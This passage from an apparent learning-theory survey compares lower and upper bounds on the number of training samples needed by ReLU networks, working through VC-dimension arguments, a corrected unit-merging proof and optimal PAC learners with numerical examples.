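In general, the count shows that most labellings of k points need a width of at least order k/(n·log(k/n)). If k is about nW_0, this lower bound is of order W_0/log W_0. With at least four inputs, k can be of order nW_0 log W_0, so the logarithms cancel and most labellings need a width within a constant factor of W_0. For deeper networks, Bartlett and colleagues bound the number of labellings in a similar way, so most labellings again need many parameters.

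Any given learner also does badly on most labellings. In the example, its probability of success, averaged over labellings, is at most e^(−250), so it succeeds more than 10% of the time on at most a fraction 10·e^(−250) of them. Since low-cost labellings and labellings that are easy for the learner are both extremely rare, almost every labelling is neither. This gives a corrected form of the theorem for ten inputs and W_0 = 1,000. For every learner, there is a distribution with a cost between 51 and 1,000 on which 7,000 samples leave an error above 5% at least 90% of the time.

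The cost here involves no minimum confidence, since the networks that shatter the points may have very small margins.

### Rare points and small errors

The bound k(1 − 4ε − δ) never exceeds k, however small ε is. This limit comes from using the uniform distribution on the points, which a learner can memorise completely with a moderate number of samples. A better construction makes most of the points rare.

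Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved that for a class of VC-dimension d, every learner needs at least

(d − 1)/(32ε)

samples. The conditions are d ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100. The theorem places no limit on the learner's computing time, and the learner may output a classifier from outside the class. It therefore applies to training at any width W when d is the VC-dimension of H_{W_0}(n).

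The proof puts probability 1 − 8ε on one point of a shattered set of size d and divides the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1 points.

1. In N = (d − 1)/(32ε) draws, the expected number that land on light points is 8εN = (d − 1)/4. By a Chernoff bound, (d − 1)/2 or more of them do so with probability at most e^(−(d−1)/12), which is at most 0.92 even for d = 2.
2. In all other cases, at least half of the light points are unseen. Together they have probability at least 4ε, and the learner guesses wrong on half of that on average. The expected error is therefore at least 2ε.
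3. Averaging over labellings, as before, yields one fixed labelling with an expected error of at least 2ε in these cases.
4. The learner can be right on the heavy point, so its error is at most 8ε. A quantity that averages at least 2ε and never exceeds 8ε must be above ε with probability at least 1/7.
5. The overall probability of failure is at least (1 − 0.92)/7, which is slightly more than 0.01. This is why δ may not exceed 1/100.

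For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 31,000 samples. The heavy point has probability 0.92, and each of the 9,999 light points has probability 0.000008. A sample of 31,000 contains about 2,500 draws from light points, so at least about 7,500 of those points are unseen. The expected error is therefore around 3%. For a class this large, the Chernoff term is negligible, and the learner fails with probability at least about 1/7.

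The constant 32 can be improved. A point of probability p contributes at least ½·p·(1 − p)^N to the expected error. This contribution is small when p is very small, because the point rarely comes up, and when p is large, because the learner has almost certainly seen it. It is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), where it is about 1/(2eN). With d − 1 such points and the rest of the probability on a heavy one, the expected error is about (d − 1)/(2eN). Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give the corresponding bound: with fewer than (d − 1)/(2eε) samples, every learner has an expected error of at least ε on some distribution. In the example, that is about 184,000 samples.

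Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, also give each light point probability 1/N, but they bound the probability of failure instead of the expected error. Their lower bound is (d − 1)/(12ε) samples for δ up to 1/20, or about 83,000 in the example. The probabilities of the light points add up to at most 1 only if N is at least d − 1, so at the sample size in the bound, ε must be at most 1/12, although they state the result for ε up to 1/2.

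The table compares the bounds for a VC-dimension of 10,000. The first four rows use δ = 0.01.

| Source | Bound | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumer and colleagues | d(1 − 2(ε(1 − δ) + δ)) | 8,810 | 9,602 |
| Yu and colleagues | d(1 − 4ε − δ) | 7,900 | 9,500 |
| Ehrenfeucht and colleagues | (d − 1)/(32ε) | about 6,200 | about 31,000 |
| Devroye and Lugosi | (d − 1)/(12ε) | about 16,700 | about 83,000 |
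| Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, expected error | (d − 1)/(2eε) | about 36,800 | about 184,000 |

The bound with the heavy point and the constant 32 is the weakest of the five at ε = 0.05, but it grows like 1/ε and exceeds the first two when ε is small enough.

Another lower bound on the number of samples does not depend on d. Blumer and colleagues prove it with two points, which have probabilities 1 − ε and ε. Suppose two rules in the class agree on the first point and disagree on the second. If the sample contains only the first point, the learner cannot tell the rules apart, and its error is at least ε under one of them. Such a sample has probability (1 − ε)^N, so at least ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ) samples are necessary. For ε = δ = 0.01, this bound is 456, which is small compared with the terms that contain d.

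All these bounds assume that each input has a single label. With noisy labels, a point in the sample may come with its less likely label, so the learner needs several draws of the same point to find out which label is more common. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives a lower bound of d/(320ε²) samples for this case, where ε is the excess over the lowest error any classifier in the class can reach. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 312,500 samples.

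### A different bad labelling for each learner

The bounds show that every learner does badly on some distribution, which may differ from one learner to the next. No labelling is bad for all learners, because for each labelling there is a learner that ignores the data and always outputs that labelling. This learner needs no samples when its labelling is correct, but it does very badly on most other distributions.

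Only the labels have to depend on the learner. The points and their probabilities are the same for all learners at a given N and ε, as *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* points out for the heavy-point construction.

The hard labelling depends on the learner, but one labelling can defeat many learners at once. In the example with k = 10,000, a given learner with at most 7,000 samples does well on at most 10·e^(−250) of all labellings, which is less than one in 10^107. A list of a million learners, each tried at every sample size up to 7,000, gives about seven billion combinations. The labellings on which at least one combination does well are still only a tiny fraction of the total, so some labelling defeats every learner on the list at all of these sample sizes. The list could include empirical risk minimisation at a million different widths, but it has to be fixed before the labelling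 is chosen.

For larger samples, the bad distribution has to change with N, because a learner that memorises what it has seen will eventually see every point of any fixed distribution over k points. Devroye and Lugosi note that the bad distributions in their bounds vary with the sample size. In their construction, each light point has probability 1/N, so these points become rarer as the sample grows.

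A lower bound on the samples needed to learn a class of functions does not show that any particular function in the class is hard to learn. *Arithmetic functions and learning theory* (2026) considers a class that contains the arithmetic function μ_R and has a VC-dimension of at least cR for some constant c. It concludes that a learner which succeeds on the whole class, and hence on μ_R, needs at least cR/32 samples. This is correct for learners that must handle the whole class, but a learner designed for μ_R alone could output it without any data.

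Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) ran into the same limitation in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?* Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position of the input, while each unit in a fully connected network has a separate weight for every input. The VC-dimension shows that each training algorithm for fully connected networks has some hard task, but that task may be easy for another algorithm. Li and colleagues wanted one task that is hard for every such algorithm.

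The lower bound comes from a symmetry that many training algorithms share. If all the training inputs and the test input are rotated in the same way, a fully connected network trained by gradient descent from random Gaussian weights makes predictions with the same distribution as before. In the simplest example, each input has n coordinates. One coordinate, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the rest are 0. The label is the sign of the nonzero coordinate. After fewer than n/2 samples, the nonzero coordinate of a new input has probability at least 1/2 of being one that no training example used. The new input is then perpendicular to all the training inputs. Because of the symmetry, the prediction can depend on the new input only through its inner products with the training inputs, which are all zero. The prediction therefore has the same distribution for both signs and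 is wrong half the time, so the error is at least 1/4 for every algorithm with this symmetry.

This distribution is fixed and explicit, and a single ReLU unit is enough to express it. If s is the sum of the coordinates, the function ReLU(s + 1) − 1 equals +1 on the positive inputs and −1 on the negative ones. The need for n/2 samples therefore comes from the number of inputs and the symmetry of the algorithm, not from the width. For a harder task with Gaussian inputs, Li and colleagues prove that all algorithms with this symmetry need on the order of n² samples, while a convolutional network needs a number that does not grow with n.

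## A lower bound that holds for every distribution of a given cost

Unlike the worst-case bound, a second theorem by Yu and colleagues applies to each distribution separately. Suppose that no network of width W_0 has accuracy above 1 − ε on D, and that W_0 is at least 2^(n+1). Take any training set from D whose size N satisfies

N ≤ W_0^(1/(n+1)) · (n + 1)/e

Then for every width W, some empirical risk minimiser of width W has accuracy at most 1 − ε on D.

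The theorem has no failure probability δ because it holds for every training set that D can produce. Some minimiser would still fail even if an expert picked the N most instructive examples by hand.

In the worst-case theorem one can choose ε freely, but here it depends on D and W_0. If D has k equally likely inputs and a cost above W_0, every network of width W_0 mislabels at least one input, which guarantees only ε = 1/k, or one in a million for a million inputs. To conclude that some minimiser has an error of 5%, one needs a width W_0 at which no network exceeds 95% accuracy.

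For W up to W_0, the theorem is trivial, since every network of width W is in H_{W_0}(n). For larger W, accurate networks may exist, but the proof constructs a minimiser of width W that classifies inputs exactly as some network of width W_0 would.

### Merging hidden units

Changing a network's output only at inputs other than the N training inputs leaves its training loss unchanged. Suppose the training inputs are 0.2 and 0.8, and a network contains the units ReLU(x − 0.3) and ReLU(x − 0.5), both with output weight 1. Both units are off at 0.2 and on at 0.8, where they contribute 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Two copies of the averaged unit ReLU(x − 0.4) also contribute 0 at 0.2 and 0.8 at 0.8. At x = 0.45, however, the original units contribute 0.15 and the copies 0.1.

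The proof applies this replacement to the whole network.

1. Take any empirical risk minimiser F of width W. Put two hidden units in the same group if they have the same activation pattern and their output weights have the same sign.
2. For a group of m units, average the vectors |a_i|·w_i and the numbers |a_i|·b_i. The results lie between −1 and 1, because every a_i, w_i and b_i does.
3. Replace the group by m copies of the unit with these averaged weights. Give each copy output weight +1 or −1, according to the sign of the group, and leave b_0 unchanged.
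4. At a training point where the group is on, every term |a_i|(w_i·x + b_i) is at least zero. Their average is too, so the m copies add up to the old total. At a training point where the group is off, no term is positive, so the copies output zero, as the old units did.
5. The new network G therefore has the same training loss as F. It also has width W and all its parameters are in range, so it is an empirical risk minimiser as well.
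6. The m copies in a group act like one unit with hidden weights m times as large. G therefore computes the same function as a network with only one unit per group. If some of the enlarged weights exceed 1, the rescaling from the first section brings them back into range without changing any signs.
7. If there are at most W_0 groups, this narrow network belongs to H_{W_0}(n), so its accuracy is at most 1 − ε. G gives every input the same label and has the same accuracy.

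It remains to count the groups. By Sauer's lemma for half-spaces, N training points allow at most (eN/(n + 1))^(n+1) activation patterns if N is at least n + 1. For smaller N, there are at most 2^N patterns, which is less than 2^(n+1). Each pattern gives at most two groups, one for each sign. The number of groups is therefore at most W_0 if W_0/2 ≥ 2^(n+1) and

N ≤ (W_0/2)^(1/(n+1)) · (n + 1)/e

This is the theorem with W_0/2 in place of W_0.

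### Why the signs matter

The printed proof does not separate the signs. It forms one group per pattern, averages the products a_i·w_i and a_i·b_i with their signs, and gives every copy output weight +1. This can change the outputs on the training points. Take the training inputs 1/4 and 3/4, where both units of the following network are on:

- Original network: ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − x), with outputs −1/2 and 1/2.
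- Merged network: 2·ReLU(x − 1/2), with outputs 0 and 1/2.

Giving the copies output weight −1 does not help, because the original pair produces outputs of both signs and a ReLU unit with a fixed output weight cannot.

The printed merge also fails when all output weights are negative. With the single training example x = 1, y = −1, the width-1 minimiser is −ReLU(x + 1) − 1, which outputs −3 at x = 1. The merge turns it into ReLU(−x − 1) − 1, which outputs −1 there, so the result is not a minimiser. The printed proof also omits the rescaling in step 6. Without that rescaling, the narrow network can have weights far above 1.

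Other work on ReLU networks with one hidden layer merges units with positive output weights separately from units with negative ones. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, combine all units that share a pattern into two, one for each sign. Mishkin and Pilanci (2023), in *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks*, likewise keep two weight vectors per pattern. They need only one per pattern for gated ReLU units, in which a separate vector determines whether the unit is on. A gated unit that is on can output negative numbers, so one unit can combine contributions of both signs.

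### The bound in numbers

For ten inputs and W_0 = 1,000,000, the theorem as printed covers up to 14 samples and the corrected version up to 13. The printed figure is also correct in this case, because 14 points have at most 2^14 patterns and hence at most 32,768 groups, far fewer than a million. The worst-case bound for the same width is of order nW_0, or 10,000,000 samples.

The theorem's lower bound on the number of samples grows very slowly with the width W_0. At n = 10, W_0 has to be 2,048 times as large to double the bound.

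A simpler count gives a better result here. N points never have more than 2^N activation patterns, whatever the dimension, so there are at most 2^(N+1) groups. The argument therefore works whenever

N ≤ log₂(W_0) − 1

without any condition on W_0. For W_0 = 1,000,000, this covers 18 samples. The formula from Sauer's lemma overtakes it at n = 10 only when W_0 exceeds about 26 billion.

Thomas Cover's exact count of the ways in which half-spaces can divide points, which Nakhleh and Nowak use, is at least as good as both. N points in n dimensions have at most

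2·[C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, n)]

activation patterns. For N up to n + 1, this equals 2^N.

The table gives the largest N that each version covers for ten inputs, next to the order of the worst-case bound.

| W_0 | Corrected theorem | log₂(W_0) − 1 | Cover's count | nW_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 13 | 18 | 19 | 10 million |
| 1 billion | 24 | 28 | 35 | 10 billion |
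| 1 trillion | 46 | 38 | 66 | 10 trillion |

The condition W_0 ≥ 2^(n+1) makes the original theorem unusable in practice for images. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so W_0 would have to be at least 2^785, or about 2 × 10^236. A distribution on k points never needs more than k − 1 units, so the theorem could apply only to distributions with more than 10^236 possible pictures. Such distributions exist, since there are about 10^1888 different pictures with 256 grey levels, but no computer could store a network with more than 10^236 units.

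Without the condition, the corrected formula would give 293 samples for n = 784 and W_0 = 1,000,000. The merging argument does not support that number, because 293 points in general position in 784 dimensions have all 2^293 patterns. The logarithmic version does apply and again gives 18 samples.

### The order of the quantifiers

The two kinds of lower bound differ in what may depend on what:

- Worst-case bound: for every learner, there is a distribution of cost at most W_0 on which it fails.
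- Every-distribution bound: there is a learner that fails on every distribution for which width W_0 is not enough.

The learner in the bound that holds for every distribution first finds an empirical risk minimiser and then merges its units. Merging requires only the training inputs and the minimiser's weights, so the procedure is the same for all distributions. "Fails" means that the learner's accuracy is no higher than the best achievable at width W_0.

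No lower bound can hold for every learner and every distribution, because a learner that always outputs the right classifier for D needs no samples. A lower bound must therefore either let the distribution depend on the learner, as the guessing argument does, or restrict the learner, as this theorem does.

Even among empirical risk minimisers, a tie-breaking rule designed for D could always choose a good one if one exists. The theorem therefore applies to at least one minimiser of each width, but not necessarily to all of them.

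The theorem is also limited to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, because the merging argument, unlike the guessing argument, applies only to them.

### Why the bound is so weak

Yu and colleagues say the bound is relatively loose because it covers all distributions and data sets. For example, when counting groups, the proof has to allow for the largest number of activation patterns that any N inputs could produce, although the actual number depends strongly on where the inputs lie.

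Mishkin and Pilanci state the number of patterns in terms of the rank of the data matrix, which can be much smaller than the number of input coordinates. If all the inputs lie in one plane inside the 784-dimensional cube, each hidden unit divides them along a straight line, so Cover's count with n = 2 gives at most N² − N + 2 patterns. For W_0 = 1,000,000, the merging argument then applies to up to 707 samples instead of 18. If all the inputs lie on a single line, there are at most 2N patterns, and the argument applies to up to 250,000 samples. A theorem that holds for every distribution has to use the smallest of these numbers, 18.

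The merged bound can be far below the number of samples a distribution requires. Suppose a billion equally likely points in ten dimensions are each labelled by a fair coin flip. The count of labellings from the section on shattering shows that, for almost every outcome of the flips, no network of width 1,000,000 reaches 95% accuracy. The theorem therefore applies with ε = 0.05 and W_0 = 1,000,000, but it shows only that 13 samples are not enough. By the guessing argument, even the best learner needs about 2.3 billion samples to reach 5% expected error.

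The bound is weak partly because it holds for every distribution, and partly because the theorem requires the failing network to have exactly the lowest training loss possible at width W with capped weights. Changing that requirement gives much larger bounds that still hold for every distribution.

Suppose the failing network only has to label every training example correctly. N − 1 units can fit any N distinct points, so a network of width W_0 can fit any training set of up to W_0 + 1 points, and by assumption its accuracy is at most 1 − ε. If the points are in general position, as they almost surely are when the inputs have a probability density, the tent construction fits 2n⌊W_0/3⌋ points. For n = 10 and W_0 = 1,000,000, that is 6,666,660 samples, close to the 7,000,000 in the worst-case theorem for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. However, the network that fits them may have a tiny margin, and so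 a training loss near 0.69 per example, the same as for an output of zero. An empirical risk minimiser could have a much lower loss.

Weight decay, a common training method, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, instead of capping each weight. Mishkin and Pilanci show that if the network is wide enough, some optimal network for this objective has no more active units than there are training examples. Given the assumption about W_0, some optimal network therefore has accuracy at most 1 − ε for any N up to W_0. In the example, the bound rises from 19 samples to a million.

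Nakhleh and Nowak study a stricter objective. Among all networks whose outputs equal the labels exactly, they minimise the sum of |a_i·w_ij|^p over all hidden units i and their input weights and constants w_ij, with p between 0 and 1. They prove that every optimal network has at most N active units, so if N is at most W_0, every optimal network has accuracy at most 1 − ε. This gives a lower bound on N for this learner that is linear in the width, holds for every distribution, and does not depend on which optimal network the learner picks.

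The same idea almost works for H_W(n), but the cap on the weights can require extra units. After merging, F's training outputs are a sum over groups, and each group's coefficient is the number of copies in it. These coefficients satisfy N + 1 linear equations, N for the outputs and one for the total width. By linear programming, the equations also have a nonnegative solution with at most N + 1 nonzero coefficients. The new coefficients may be fractions, and a coefficient of 2.4 requires three units because a single unit's output weight cannot exceed 1. Rounding up can add as many as N units.

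The result is a network of width at most W + N that has a training loss as low as the best at width W but computes the same function as a network of width N + 1. If N + 1 is at most W_0, this network's accuracy is at most 1 − ε. When W is a billion and N is a million, the extra width is only 0.1% of W. So the requirement of an exact minimiser at one fixed width is a large part of why this approach gives only a logarithmic bound.

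### Whether training finds the merged network

Gradient descent need not find the minimiser that the theorem constructs. A path of constant training loss connects any minimiser to its merged version. The path first raises the size of each nonzero output weight to 1 and shrinks the unit's hidden weights in proportion, which does not change the function. It then moves the units in each group gradually towards their average, which changes neither their activation patterns nor their total contribution at any training point. Because the loss is constant along this path, gradient descent has no slope to follow towards the merged network.

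*The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar path for units whose weight vectors point in the same direction and whose output weights have the same sign. Merging these units leaves the function unchanged everywhere. If units share only an activation pattern, merging them changes the outputs between the training points, which can raise or lower the accuracy.

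Mishkin and Pilanci's experiments show how much networks that minimise the same training objective can differ in test accuracy. The researchers trained networks with weight decay on ten small classification data sets, then used different rules to select among the optimal solutions. On a data set about Parkinson's disease, the median test accuracy ranged from 65% to 88% depending on the rule. On one about colic in horses, it ranged from 59% to 85%. One rule used the test labels to pick the network, so the upper figures don't measure what a learner could achieve. But the results do show that the same training set can have both good and bad minimisers.

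Nakhleh and Nowak compared training methods on two synthetic data sets. Networks trained with their penalty became sparse much earlier than those trained with the standard optimiser Adam, with or without weight decay. So ordinary training did not quickly produce the kind of network that the linear bounds rely on. The theorem that holds for every distribution does not determine whether a learner that ends up with many distinct units does better or worse than the merged network.

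## How many samples are enough, and how far apart the bounds are

Yu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of samples, stated in terms of the same expressive cost. Suppose H_{W_0}(n) expresses a distribution D with a confidence c of at most W_0. Leaving out constant factors, every empirical risk minimiser of width W has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, if

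W ≥ W_0/(cε) and N ≥ (nW_0/(cε))² · log(4n) + ln(2/δ)/ε²

The guarantee holds for each distribution separately and for all of its minimisers, so it does not depend on how training breaks ties. The trained width W does not appear in the condition on N.

### Copies of a small network

The proof compares the minimiser with a network made of many copies of the small one.

1. Take a network of width W_0 that expresses D with confidence c. Replace its constant b_0 by one more hidden unit, sign(b_0)·ReLU(|b_0|). A network of width W has room for k = ⌊W/(W_0 + 1)⌋ copies side by side. Their outputs add up, so the combined network is right by a margin of at least kc on every possible input, and all its parameters are still between −1 and 1.
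2. The combined network has a loss below e^(−kc) on each training example. The minimiser's average training loss cannot be higher.
3. An example on which the minimiser's margin is below kc/2 adds at least ln(1 + e^(−kc/2)) to the total loss. At most a fraction e^(2−kc/2) of the training examples can therefore have such a small margin.
4. Cut off the minimiser's outputs at ±kc/2, which leaves their signs unchanged. The average of y times the output over the training set is then close to kc/2, the largest possible value.
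5. The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its members can match random labels, and it limits how far the average can drop on fresh data. For networks with capped weights, the drop is at most of order nW·√(log(4n)/N), plus smaller terms.
6. An average close to the maximum of kc/2 on fresh data is possible only if most signs are right. Dividing the drop by kc/2 gives an error of order nW/(kc√N). Since W/k is about W_0, this equals nW_0/(c√N).

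The trained width cancels in the last step. A network twice as wide can produce outputs twice as large, which doubles the Rademacher complexity, but it also has room for twice as many copies, which doubles the margin. The VC-dimension does not depend on margins and grows with W, so a bound based on it requires more samples for wider networks.

The width condition is stricter than the proof requires because Yu and colleagues replace the exponential term 2e^(2−kc/2) with a multiple of W_0/(cW). For W_0 = 1,000 and c = 1, the exponential term is 1.3% with k = 14 copies, or 14,014 units. The simplified version, with its constant, requires about 435,000 units to reach 5%. The theorem also extends to networks whose training loss is up to q times the minimum. Allowing a loss 100 times the minimum requires ten more copies and no additional samples.

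Some width beyond the minimum is necessary, though. Yu and colleagues construct a distribution in which 99% of the examples belong to two classes that lie very close together, and 1% are outliers. One hidden unit can separate the two classes, but only with a tiny margin, so doing this lowers the loss less than fitting the outliers with a large margin. With one hidden unit, some network has at least 99% accuracy, but every network that minimises the loss has at most 60%, however large the sample.

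The choice of loss function also matters. Cross-entropy always decreases as the margin grows, whereas squared error reaches its minimum once the output equals the label. In another example by Yu and colleagues, the label depends only on the first coordinate, and the other coordinates are noise. A sufficiently wide network can fit every training label exactly from the noise alone. Its squared error on the training set is then zero, but its accuracy on new data is 50%.

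### What a small confidence costs

At a fixed width, the number of samples grows like 1/c², where c is the confidence, so a distribution with confidence 1/64 needs 4,096 times as many samples as one with confidence 1. Copying a network multiplies its width and its confidence by about the same factor, so the bound depends on the ratio W_0/c.

The distance between the classes limits this ratio. If oppositely labelled points lie within distance r of each other, confidence c requires a width of at least 2c/(r√n), so the formula for N never falls below 4n/(rε)². For ten inputs, r = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this minimum is 160 million samples. The minimum applies even when a flat gap separates the classes and a single hidden unit can express the distribution.

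### The gap for a cost of 1,000

With n = 10, W_0 = 1,000, c = 1 and ε = 0.05, the upper bound without constants is (10,000/0.05)² · log(40), or about 1.5 × 10^11 samples. The constants in the proof raise it to about 2 × 10^15. The worst-case theorem for the same cost shows only that 7,000 samples are too few.

These two figures describe different distributions, because the worst-case theorem puts no condition on the confidence. One can repeat the lower bound at confidence 1 with corners of the ten-dimensional cube. For a corner with s ≥ 2 ones, a unit can have weight 1/(s − 1) on those coordinates, weight −1/(s − 1) on the others, and constant −1. It then outputs 1/(s − 1) at that corner and zero at every other corner. For s = 0 or 1, a similar unit outputs 1 at the corner and zero at the others.

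Suppose 333 corners with at most four ones each are labeled arbitrarily. At most 166 have the rarer label, and six units per corner are enough to raise the output at each of these by 2. With a constant of −1 (or all signs reversed), the network classifies all 333 corners correctly with a margin of 1, using at most 996 units. Networks of width 1,000 therefore shatter at least 333 points with confidence 1. By the bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, for every learner there is some distribution over these points on which it needs at least about 1,200 samples to bring its expected error to 5%. At equal confidence, the known bounds are about eight orders of magnitude apart.

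### Deeper networks and a test on images

For networks with more layers, Yu and colleagues obtain a far weaker guarantee. If a network with D_0 layers (counting the output layer) and width W_0 expresses the distribution with confidence c, let

K = 2^(D_0+2) · W_0^(D_0−1) · n/c

Minimisers that are wide and deep enough then reach error ε with on the order of K^(2n)·ln(K/δ)/ε² samples. Even for one hidden layer, with the values above, K is 160,000 and K^(2n) is about 10^104. The proof divides the cube into cells so small that a network with a large margin at one point of a cell cannot change sign within it. It then requires enough samples to land in every cell that matters, and the number of cells grows like K^n. Yu and colleagues call the bound loose and leave open whether a polynomial one exists.

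They also ran two experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and clipped every parameter to between −1 and 1 after each gradient step. In one experiment, they varied the width from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100. In the other, they trained networks of width 200, 400 and 600 on 10% to 100% of the training set, in steps of 10%. Test accuracy rose with width and with data, fastest when either was small. A network of width 200 trained on all the data did about as well as one of width 400 trained on 40% of it.

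These results match the direction of the theorem but do not test its rates. With 784 inputs and 60,000 examples, the sampling term in the proof exceeds 265 even with W_0/c set to zero, and a bound on the error gives no information once it exceeds 1.

### What a free choice of learner can achieve

The bound is large partly because it covers every minimiser at every sufficient width. A learner that uses only networks of width W_0 can rely on the VC-dimension d of H_{W_0}(n) instead. Blumer and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in a class that labels all N training examples correctly has error at most

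(2/N) · (d·log₂(2eN/d) + log₂(2/δ))

For ten inputs and width 1,000, d is below 240,000, so about 110 million samples are enough for an error of 5%, whatever the confidence. For the flat gap of width 0.01, d is 11 for half-spaces, so about 5,000 samples are enough instead of 160 million. The bound applies only to a network that fits all the labels, and a network of width W_0 that minimises the empirical cross-entropy may not fit them all.

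Solving this bound for N gives the classical upper bound from the first section, which exceeds the lower bound for every learner by a factor of log(1/ε). Some learners do need this extra factor, including some that use ReLU networks. For example, if the data are drawn uniformly from 100,000 points on the closed curve in ten dimensions, all labeled −1, about 5,500 points remain unseen after 290,000 samples. Each hidden unit can single out any five points of the curve, so a network of width 1,000 can label 5,000 unseen points +1 and still fit every training example, with an error of 5%. Such a network exists until fewer than 5,000 points remain unseen, which takes about 100,000·ln(20) ≈ 300,000 samples.

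For decades, nobody knew whether a better learner could avoid the logarithm. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, gave a learner that does. For every class of VC-dimension d, it needs at most

(1800/ε) · (d + ln(18/δ))

samples, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. The learner trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data, each consistent with its own part, and takes a majority vote. To build the parts, it repeatedly splits the data into four quarters and makes three recursive calls on the first quarter. Each call also receives two of the other three quarters, so each of these is missing from exactly one call. If the classifiers from that call are often wrong in some region, the missing quarter probably contains examples from the region, and all classifiers trained on those examples must get them right. The groups therefore seldom make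 the same mistake.

A simpler vote also works. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, split the data into three equal parts, trained one consistent classifier on each and took a majority vote. They proved that the expected error has the optimal order d/N, which a single consistent classifier cannot guarantee. Their bound at a fixed probability of failure still contained a doubly logarithmic factor. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, removed that factor.

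These results settle how the number of samples grows, but their constants are large. For d = 240,000 and ε = 0.05, Hanneke's formula gives 8.6 billion samples, 80 times the older bound for any consistent classifier. It is smaller than the older bound only for errors below about 10^(−267). The constant in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem is 10 million.

The advantage of voting depends on noise-free labels. When even the best classifier in the class makes a substantial number of errors, choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors already achieves the optimal order, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) gives a single learner that is optimal up to constants at every level of unavoidable error.

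The table collects the figures for ten inputs, cost 1,000 and an error of 5%.

| Statement | Samples |
|---|---|
| Every learner has a higher expected error on some distribution | fewer than about 37,000 |
| Some width-1,000 network that fits all the labels can still fail | 290,000 |
| Every width-1,000 network that fits all the labels succeeds | 110 million |
| Hanneke's vote succeeds | 8.6 billion |
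| Every sufficiently wide cross-entropy minimiser succeeds, at confidence 1 | 1.5 × 10^11 without constants, 2 × 10^15 with them |

### Linear or quadratic growth

The lower bound grows linearly with nW_0 and with 1/ε, while the bound for cross-entropy minimisers is quadratic in both. Zhu, Jeon and Van Roy (2023), in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?*, measured how the number of samples needed grows under ordinary training. They generated data from random ReLU networks with 1 to 128 inputs and one hidden layer of 1 to 128 units, and added noise to the outputs. They then trained new networks, chose the width by validation, and doubled the sample size until the average error fell below a target. They ran at least 32 trials for each setting.

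The number of samples needed was almost proportional to the number of inputs times the width of the generating network. It was also roughly proportional to 1/ε, though it grew faster for very small errors. The experiment used real-valued outputs and squared error, so it does not test the classification theorem directly. But it suggests that the quadratic dependence on nW_0 overestimates the samples needed for networks with typical random weights.

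Quadratic growth in 1/ε can be unavoidable in other settings. *How Many Samples Are Needed to Train a Deep Neural Network?* (Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer, 2024) studies regression with noisy outputs and Gaussian inputs, using networks whose absolute weights have a bounded sum. It proves that every estimator has a squared error of at least order √(log(n)/N) on some such network. Reaching a squared error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, whereas linear regression takes on the order of 1/ε. The result does not apply to noise-free labels, where Blumer and colleagues' bound grows only like 1/ε up to a logarithm.

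### Counting parameters when depth is free

Width measures network size only when depth is fixed. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, count parameters instead and allow ReLU networks of any depth and width. A memorization algorithm outputs a network that labels every training example correctly. N_D is the smallest number of parameters that is enough to memorize samples of any size from the distribution D. It is finite because the classes are a positive distance apart, so finitely many small balls cover the data and a network of one fixed size can label all the balls.

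Their lower bound states that no memorization algorithm reaches error ε with probability at least 1 − δ on every distribution D with

N ≥ v · N_D²/ln²(N_D) · (1 − 2ε − δ)

samples, where v is a fixed constant. The proof applies the guessing argument to k corners of the cube with arbitrary labels. Because deep networks can store labels in the digits of their weights, on the order of √k·ln(k) parameters are enough for each labelling, so k is at least of order N_D²/ln²(N_D).

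The theorem rules out a single algorithm that succeeds on all distributions with this many samples, but it does not show that each distribution needs about N_D² samples. Suppose one point has probability 0.99 and a million randomly labelled corners share the remaining 0.01. For almost every labelling, N_D is on the order of a thousand, up to logarithmic factors, but a learner that has seen the first point once has an error of at most 1%.

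For an upper bound, Yu and colleagues prove that a memorization algorithm succeeds with about N_D²·ln(N_D/(ε²δ))/ε² samples if its network never has more than N_D parameters, though their proof gives an extra factor of ln(N_D). Networks with P parameters can shatter at most order P² points, so the bound of Blumer and colleagues gives a smaller upper bound, of order (N_D²·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. For fixed ε and δ, this differs from the lower bound only by a factor of ln²(N_D).

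The limit on the network's size is essential. For any distribution with a bounded density and any sample size N, some memorization network with about √N parameters, up to logarithms and a term for the input dimension, has accuracy of at most 51%. This network stores the positions of the training examples of one class and gives the other label to almost everything else. Its size grows with the sample, so its VC-dimension can grow as fast as N. Limiting only the width is not enough, because for every fixed width there is a distribution, with input dimension greater than that width, on which no memorization network of that width exceeds 51% accuracy.

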